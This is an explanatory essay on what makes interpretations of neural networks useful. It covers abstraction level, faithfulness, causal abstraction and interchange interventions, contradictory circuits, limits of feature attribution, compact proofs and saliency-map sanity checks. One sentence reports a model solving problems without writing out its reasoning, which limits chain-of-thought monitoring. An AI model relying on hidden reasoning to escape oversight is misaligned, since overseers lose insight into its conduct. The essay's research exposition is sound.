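# What Makes an Interpretation of a Neural Network Useful

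## What an interpretation is, who uses it and what is asked of it

An interpretation of a neural network describes, in terms people can understand, how the network produces its behaviour. Neural networks are used in chatbots, image classifiers and much of medical and financial prediction. Scientists, companies and regulators all want interpretations of them, for different reasons. Researchers call the field interpretability or explainability, and usually use the two terms interchangeably. An interpretation of a single output, such as one diagnosis, is usually called an explanation.

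A persuasive description can be wrong, and even an accurate one can be useless. So it helps to ask separately how coarse a description is, how well it matches the real computation, whether anyone can act on it, and whether an outsider can check it.

### What a network computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers to produce another list. For a lending model, the input might be an applicant's income, debts and years at one address; for a language model, it is text converted into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes every sum through a simple rule, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A basic layer computes $h = f(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the input list, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ a list of constants, $f$ the simple rule and $h$ the output list.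 The numbers in $h$ are the layer's activations, and a neuron is the unit that computes one of them. Language models also have a step called attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The last layer produces the answer, such as an estimated chance of repayment or a score for every word that might come next.

A neural network's weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, to reduce the error in the output. Developers design this procedure, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

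Someone who has the weights can carry out every multiplication and still not know why the model acts as it does. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical literature, gives two reasons. There are too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time, and the neurons interact in such complicated ways that scientists cannot easily match the neurons' activity to anything recognisable in the data. Looking at neurons one by one does not help much, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is the "superposition hypothesis", that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is possible because only a few features are active at once.

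A network may also learn a method that no person would try. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, so 9 + 5 makes 2. People would do this with ordinary carrying. The network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which in effect turns numbers into waves and combines them, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Image models have also learned to recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

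### The main kinds of interpretation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, which is to differentiate the output with respect to each part of the input. A word or pixel counts as important if a tiny change to it would change the output a lot. The scores hold only for that input and very similar ones.

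Other methods use the network's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, for example whether a sentence is in the past tense. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. The rewriting loses some information. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, researchers propose, carries out one task. They test such proposals by intervention, which means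 deliberately changing an internal value and observing the output.

Other interpretations are in ordinary language, such as the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Reading it takes no extra work, but the model may do much of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

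A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text from a language model's activations. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for a close match between the original and the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that this training does not explicitly reward readable or faithful text, but find that the text becomes more informative as training continues. The descriptions can also be wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the model's input.

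All of these start from a finished model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the outset, such as a short decision tree, a formula with few terms, or a "concept bottleneck" network, which computes human-named concepts first and bases its decision on them. Madsen and colleagues warn that often only part of such a model is readable, and they give attention as an example. In the older language models where people read attention weights as a list of which words mattered, an opaque network had already mixed the words together before attention weighed them.

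### Early attempts to say what is wanted

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant or why interpretability was good. He argued that people ask for interpretations when a model's objective, usually accuracy on test data, leaves out something they care about. He found five examples in the literature: trust, clues about cause and effect, confidence that the model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

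In one of his cases, a model for predicting death from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Someone who reads the model can catch this problem, which would not show up in a test on data from the same hospitals.

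The five aims also conflict with each other. Doctors may trust a simple model sooner, even when a less transparent one would do more for their patients. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using a simple formula. Borrowers can improve the debt ratio used in such a formula by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which leaves them no better able to repay. A model therefore seems to become easier to game when the lender explains it more clearly.

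Lipton also distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from it. He was wary of post-hoc explanations because people who tune them until users are satisfied may produce ones that sound right but mislead. He compared this to admissions officers who cite "leadership" to explain choices that are in fact racially discriminatory.

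How, then, should anyone judge an interpretation? Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and complained that evaluation mostly came down to knowing it when you see it. They proposed three kinds of test:

- Experts do the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, and the researcher counts the errors. This is the strongest evidence of usefulness and the most expensive.
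- Lay people do a simplified task. They might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- No people take part. The researcher measures a formal proxy, such as how few terms a formula has. This makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks understanding.

All three concern the reader, and none directly addresses whether the description is true of the model. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, treat that question separately. They distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation fits the model. Their third criterion is relevancy, which an interpretation has if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. A patient,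 a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genomic model, although the four should be consistent. Someone auditing a model for fairness may reasonably care more about descriptive than predictive accuracy, since the aim is to find out what the model does, including its mistakes.

Descriptive accuracy is close to what most later work calls faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an interpretation. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an interpretation, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need one.

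Usefulness also doesn't show that an interpretation reflects how the model reached its answer. They illustrated this with a hypothetical system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Such a system would do well on Doshi-Velez and Kim's expert test.

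Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose, rather than require perfect faithfulness. An interpretation is an approximation and loses information, so for some inputs it must differ from what the model does. Researchers who look for such inputs will always find them, and will keep declaring one method after another unfaithful. I think this view is right but incomplete, because someone still has to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

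### Four requirements and a refused loan

The four requirements are level of abstraction, faithfulness, actionability and auditability. The level of abstraction is how coarse the units of an interpretation are, from single neurons to whole strategies stated in words. Faithfulness is how closely the interpretation matches the computation the model performs, and mathematicians have given it several formal definitions. Actionability is how much the interpretation leads to a decision or change that nobody would otherwise have made. This definition follows *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), though researchers disagree about how far actionability should govern their work. Auditability is whether an outside party can check the interpretation's claims without trusting whoever produced it.

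Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a woman a loan because of a default eight years ago combined with her postcode. The bank could give her several kinds of explanation.

A printout of all the weights and activations involved in a computation would be a perfectly faithful record of it. But the printout would be at the wrong level of abstraction for a person, who could not read it all in a lifetime.

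The bank could instead send her a letter saying that her income was too low. A second model, trained on letters by human loan officers, might have written it. The letter sounds like something a bank would say, but the reason it gives is false. If she takes on extra shifts and applies again, the network may well refuse her again.

Whether an interpretation is actionable depends on who receives it. A truthful letter would name the old default and the postcode. The applicant cannot undo the default and is unlikely to move house for a loan, so the letter would be nearly useless to her. But a lawyer who suspects that the postcode stands in for race would find it very useful.

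Finally, the bank might tell her to pay her card balance down to a third of the limit and reapply. She does, and gets the loan, because debt also affects the network's output. This is the most useful letter, but a regulator who reads it learns nothing about the postcode. The regulator also cannot tell from one approved application whether the same advice would have worked for a similar applicant across town. Checking that would require running the network on altered applications or looking inside it, and the bank may not grant the access needed for either.

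### Who needs what

Scientists mostly want to know the general pattern and can spend days on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this global interpretability, and they call explaining a single decision local interpretability. Some scientists can tolerate a fairly unfaithful interpretation because they can test it independently. In drug discovery, for example, researchers use attribution scores to find stretches of a genome that may be responsible for producing a protein, then test them in the laboratory, where a wrong guess wastes an experiment. Scientists who study the network itself can check an interpretation only by intervening further on the network, so faithfulness matters most for their work.

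A developer wants to know what to change. Orgad and colleagues remark that a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" does little to help someone debug a failure. They also insist on comparison with a baseline, a simpler method such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little further. If the baseline fixes the fault just as well, the developer did not need the interpretation. An interpretation can help with faults that nobody thought to measure. Madsen and colleagues cite a hospital that needed people to type patient records into a computer but whose hiring process accepted only candidates with programming experience, a fault that no standard fairness metric covers.

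Different users need different things from an interpretation. A radiologist needs to know, in the vocabulary of radiology and perhaps within a minute or so, whether a diagnosis rests on clinically meaningful signs. Beisbart and Räz suggest that people like the refused applicant want the reasons that would justify the decision, and that giving those reasons requires some explanation of how the model reached it, but far less than a full scientific one. Lipton adds that for an applicant to contest the decision, the reasons must be claims that could turn out false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do.

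Auditors and regulators have the hardest job because they usually need an account of the whole system and often want to establish a negative, such as that the model does not use race or that it contains no dangerous mechanism. Most methods for looking inside a model need its weights, which companies tend to keep private. Orgad and colleagues consider the problem of verifying such claims largely unsolved even for models whose weights anyone can download.

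## Formal definitions of faithfulness and proofs of its limits

Measuring faithfulness requires a definition of what counts as a match between a description and a computation. Comparing answers is not enough, because different computations can give the same answer. One pupil can work out 1 + 2 + 3 by adding the first two numbers first, another by adding the last two first, and both will get 6. A teacher could tell the two methods apart by changing a number halfway through the calculation and seeing what came out. Causal abstraction, the best-developed formal definition of faithfulness, applies the same idea to networks.

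### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test a hypothesis about how a network computes its output. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, maps each variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer, and tests the map with interchange interventions. In each intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations at the mapped location. The researcher then runs the network on a different input, the base, with the recorded activations copied into that location, and makes the same swap for the matching variable in the algorithm. If the hypothesis and the map are right, the network and the algorithm give the same output.

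Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three digits, a + b + c. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes a + b first, stores the sum at some location in a middle layer, and adds c later. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base, for which the network outputs 6, and (4, 5, 9) as the source. Different hypotheses about the location predict different results when its contents move from the source run to the base run:

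| What the location holds | Value copied from the source run | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 14 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| a + c | 13 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| nothing the network uses | any | 6, as before |

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 15 rules it out but fits both rivals, so the researcher would need another source, such as (4, 7, 9), to tell them apart. If the source is (4, 5, 6), which Geiger and colleagues pair with this base, all three sums lead to 12 and the swap cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and the formal definition requires agreement on every pair of base and source, which means a million pairs for three digits.

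A probe gives weaker evidence than an interchange intervention because it can succeed on information that has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues show this with a small network built for the purpose. An interchange intervention detects only information that the later layers use.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

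$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

where $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables at the end of the calculation. The map has two halves: $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's values, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The equation has to hold for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and making it on the algorithm.

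Real networks seldom match the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the two give the same output. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a full statement of the theory, includes a probability distribution over swaps. The score therefore depends on which swaps the researcher samples, and a sample full of pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) would inflate the score of a wrong hypothesis.

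A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but lower interchange accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that correctly answers all four of its possible inputs, which are pairs of true/false values. The proposed algorithm has two inner variables, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network departs from the algorithm on six of them, so its interchange accuracy is 81.25% and it does not quite follow the proposed method.

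In a larger test, Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of "every", "no" and "not every". A model built on BERT, an early Google language model, got 88% right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The researchers hypothesized that the BERT model did better because it compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, as a logician would. Using interchange interventions, they found that the BERT model partly does this, but they found no such structure in the LSTM.

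The map does not have to send each variable to its own set of neurons, and in trained networks it usually cannot. In one standard task, a network is shown two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work found no group of neurons that held the result for one pair, but did find the result after rotating the activations, which means replacing the individual neurons with weighted combinations of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns the rotation by training it to make the swaps succeed. This made causal abstraction usable on ordinary networks, but it also meant that researchers were training the map to confirm their hypothesis.

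### Faithfulness up to an error

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) allows for error in its definition. A task is a set of inputs, and the circuit being interpreted must reproduce the network's output on all of them. An algorithm is an η-faithful interpretation of the circuit if it is a causal abstraction of the circuit and its output differs from the circuit's by at most η on the task's inputs. If the adding network outputs 11.9 or 12.1 where the algorithm gives 12, and their outputs never differ by more than that, the algorithm is faithful with η = 0.1.

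Sun and Toneva point out that, under their definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, with no error. They call this the trivial interpretation and remark that it is not very useful. Since their definition does not require a circuit to be small, the whole network qualifies too, as does the bank's printout of its weights. At the other extreme, anyone can describe a network as a single step that turns inputs into outputs, which is also accurate but leaves out everything about how the network works. Both descriptions satisfy a definition of faithfulness, so such a definition cannot be used to choose the level of abstraction.

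It also follows that interpretations are not unique, because they depend on the level someone chooses. "It adds three numbers", "it adds the first two and then the third", and an account of what each neuron does can all be faithful to the same network. Sun and Toneva argue that the definition has to keep this dependence on level, because without it there is no sensible way to say when two interpretations are equivalent.

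The three accounts of the adding network agree with one another, so this is no cause for concern. It would be more serious if two contradictory accounts at the same level both passed the test.

### Contradictory interpretations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such contradictions in networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds. Méloux and colleagues count 56 such formulas of the depth their network could hold.

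They first searched for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 remainders that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to read the neurons as logical steps, and found about 536 readings on average. Then they worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interchange accuracy was perfect. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 places altogether. Most of the resulting roughly 45,000 interpretations are incompatible with each other, because they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons.

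The median number of interpretations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

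These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. The circuit search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by connections that do nothing. Picking the smallest circuit may not resolve the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one interpretation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

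The evidence from language models is less alarming. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The task was always copying. After seeing A B C D earlier in the text and then A B C again, the model should produce D. The words varied in how common they were in the training data. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the models process the two differently.

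The rare-word and common-word circuits apparently do not reflect separate mechanisms. Connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Moving activations between rare-word and common-word runs did not disturb the output. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models that used separate mechanisms for two kinds of prompt, and the tests told the mechanisms apart. They think there are many circuits because the models have several redundant routes for the same information, and the search program keeps some and drops others more or less by accident.

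Two different circuit diagrams may describe the same computation, and any circuit a researcher finds is one of several. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. They also warn about a common way of scoring circuits, which keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with a test that keeps only the selected connections.

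Whether it matters that several interpretations pass the same test depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any interpretation that achieves it is enough. But an auditor might ask whether a lending model combines postcode with income. If one interpretation includes that step, another does not, and both pass the test, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model does so.

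Sun and Toneva avoid choosing between interpretations. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they estimate this by comparing activations across whole families of networks. To test this, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 network versions of each. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting methods, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. A researcher could use this approach to learn that a large model works like a small one before knowing how either works, and then interpret the small one.

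### Maps that are too powerful

The XOR results came from searching through possible interpretations of one small network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex.

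The addition example gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the network really adds a + b first, and someone wants to show that it adds b + c first. If the activations in the middle layer still contain enough information to recover all three digits, a complicated map can recover b and c and add them itself. When the time comes to make a swap, the map can find some activation from which the later layers will produce 15, and put that in. The swap succeeds, but the map has done the arithmetic. The theorem's five assumptions are mostly there to make this trick possible:

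- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, for any output, some activation leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are close to true of real language models, though they grant that the second and third can fail. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it, so they tried to find one using a second neural network as the map.

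The test used sentences in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one inner variable records the order in which the names appear. The trained map reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. It also succeeded on fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which never learn the task. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that gives the right answers. A perfect score with a map of this kind is therefore not evidence about the network.

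The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a naive view of what it takes to carry out a computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because someone can always make a table matching the object's states to the program's. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of this argument. The usual response is to restrict which tables are allowed.

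For neural networks, the natural restriction is to linear maps, such as rotations. Much interpretability research already assumes that networks store concepts as directions in the space of activations, which a linear map can find. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied causal abstraction to the language model Alpaca, allows only rotated linear subspaces. Sutter's own data give some support for this restriction. The largest model tested, with 410 million weights, started to learn the mango task after about 3,000 training steps. The powerful map scored near 100% from the start, whereas the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned.

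But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this observation into a principle, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too was learning part of the task. Networks also do not have to store information linearly. Researchers trained small networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found that the networks record a symbol's position by the size of the activation and its identity by the direction, which no linear map can separate. Insisting on linear maps therefore assumes that such cases are rare. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of none for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

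Another restriction is that the interpretation must work on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, however contrived. They see little more to ask for if the goal is only to control one fixed behaviour of one fixed network, but people almost always want to know what a system will do in cases they have not seen. Geiger and his coauthors give the example of a child who can say whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child has learned the general method, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because it was fitted to the old examples.

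Sutter and colleagues found such a failure. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training sentences, although the map did well on new sentences with familiar names. The usual practice of holding back some examples for testing is therefore too weak, and the held-back examples must differ from the training examples in some way that matters. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which linear maps passed a harder test of this sort and helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as a price comparison with the currency changed.

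Of the two restrictions, requiring generalisation seems safer, since nobody has to know in advance how networks store information. However, it does not specify how different the new inputs must be. Sutter's experiments also suggest an easy check: fitting the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is just as high, the interpretation does not depend on what the network learned.

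### Feature attributions that do no better than guessing

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input, and people use the scores to infer how the model would behave if the input changed. For example, a refused loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their chance of getting the loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot in general answer this question better than a guess.

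The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for one input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference input such as an all-black image. In symbols,

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own. Both sound like virtues, and people often cite them as reasons to trust these methods.

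Suppose a model's only feature is income, and it puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 0.7 for an income of £30,000 and at 0.4 for the baseline income of zero. Completeness forces the score for income to be 0.3. Because this score depends only on the two end values, it would be the same whether the model's output were rising, falling or flat at £30,000. Linearity extends this problem to models with many features, because a network can behave as a sum of such one-feature functions.

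This becomes a theorem under two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small range around $x$ that the user is asking about, which it nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a function can have any shape near $x$ and still be adjusted further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Then, for any two behaviours near $x$, such as rising and falling, there is a model that has the first and a model that has the second, with identical scores.

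Someone who ignores the scores and says "rising" with probability $p$ will be right about a rising model with probability $p$ and about a falling one with probability $1 - p$, which add up to 1. A rule that relies on the scores must treat two models with the same scores alike, so it cannot guarantee a higher total.

This result concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, and a user who knows more about the model can do better. For example, most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in practice, on eight standard datasets. They mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from scores near zero that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment, though such scores do not imply this.

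SHAP's scores correctly divide up an output relative to a baseline, but this doesn't answer the applicant's question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then, if possible, running the model many times on altered inputs. This simple approach can answer the applicant's question better than the more elaborate methods.

### Readable models instead of explanations

Results like these support an argument that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argued that an explanation produced after the fact is a second model that imitates the first. The two must disagree somewhere, because if they always agreed, nobody would need the first model. An explanation that matches a lending model for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and no applicant can tell which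 group she is in. Rudin also argued that a readable model need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age, income and past defaults, a short formula or a list of rules often predicts about as well as a neural network. She concluded that for decisions with serious consequences, people should build the readable model, which needs no separate explanation.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, object to how people frame this debate. They examine four standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation and argue that complexity doesn't make a thing less explainable under any of them. For instance, if an explanation deduces an event from a law, replacing the law with twenty smaller laws that together imply it leaves the deduction just as sound, only harder to follow. In their view, complexity reduces understanding, and interpretation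 means turning one explanation into another that people understand better. This seems right, but it doesn't help the applicant much. The explanation that stays valid however complex the model is would be something like a printout of all the weights, and Rudin's complaint is about the shorter versions that people can read.

Causal abstraction answers Rudin's argument more directly, because it shows that an interpretation can leave out detail without getting anything wrong. "Add a and b, then add c" is far shorter than a table of weights, and in the ideal case it correctly predicts the result of every swap. Rudin's argument applies to explanations that imitate a model's outputs imperfectly, but it does not show that every simplification is of this kind. In practice, interchange accuracy on large networks rarely reaches 100%, so most interpretations produced so far make some wrong predictions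 about the network.

The choice also depends on the task. A bank that decides loans from a dozen numbers can probably use a readable model, and it should have to justify not using one. But nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

### Proofs that use an interpretation

An interpretation can also help to prove something about a network, and then its faithfulness affects how much one can prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers then set out to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each.

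The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, which gives an exact bound on its accuracy. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, and checking them takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work. Gross and colleagues used an interpretation to get proofs between these extremes, short but still informative.

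They found that the network's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and that the network then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the four numbers makes almost no difference. A proof can use such facts to skip cases. One of their proofs splits the network into its separate paths and ignores the order of the inputs, so it has to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than the full check, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that use more of the interpretation need only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees only about 70%.

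The guarantee falls because no interpretation covers everything in the network. A proof has to assume that the parts left out always push the output in the wrong direction, and a less faithful interpretation forces it to assume this about more of the network. In some proofs that treated these parts crudely, the guaranteed accuracy dropped to about three in a million. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful interpretations gave better guarantees.

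For an auditor, this method has a considerable advantage over the others. A mistaken interpretation may weaken the bound, but the bound still holds. The contradictory interpretations of the XOR network would not invalidate it either. A regulator who has the weights can repeat the calculation without trusting the people who interpreted the network.

Compact proofs are hard to scale to larger models. Gross and colleagues repeated their work on another 604 models, which all had the same simple design but handled inputs of different lengths. They name the leftover parts of the models, which they call noise, as the main obstacle to scaling. In normal operation, the noise from different components is small and does not all point in the same direction. A proof can't use this fact unless someone understands how the noise combines, and if it assumes the worst case at every component, the possible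 error soon becomes too large for the result to be useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading interpretations on accuracy and simplicity together. It cites two later papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Wu and colleagues studied small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, and these networks are still far simpler than language models.

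A proof also needs an exactly stated property, such as "outputs the largest of four numbers". A regulator who wanted proof that a model "does not use race" would first have to decide what counts as using it, and no one has a formal statement of "contains no dangerous mechanism".

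## Controlled tests of faithfulness

No one knows the correct interpretation of an ordinary trained network, so researchers create cases in which they know what an interpretation should show. They may erase everything a network has learned and check whether the interpretation changes, as it should if it reflected that learning. Or they may build a network to work in a chosen way and check whether a method correctly identifies how it works.

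### Randomising the weights

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a picture that highlights the important pixels. By 2018 there were many ways to make one, and people often judged the maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test. The researcher makes a map for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and makes the map again. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so if the map stays the same, it was not showing what the network had learned.

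Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

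Randomising the network's top layers scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as evidence for the answer and which as evidence against it, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible in the map. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the outline appears whatever the network does, and someone judging by eye could easily mistake the map for a real explanation.

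In a second test, the networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. They matched the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label.

Whether a method fails depends partly on how much change the researcher demands. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) repeated the weight test on chest X-rays. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than its maps for two randomly chosen images. Both methods that had failed in 2018 passed by this standard. The test can rule a method out but cannot show that it is faithful, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless scribbles would also produce a different map for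 every network.

### Deleting parts of the input

Deletion tests compare an attribution with the model's behaviour. The researcher removes the pixels or words with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. If the scores are right, the output should fall further than when the researcher removes the same number of pixels or words at random.

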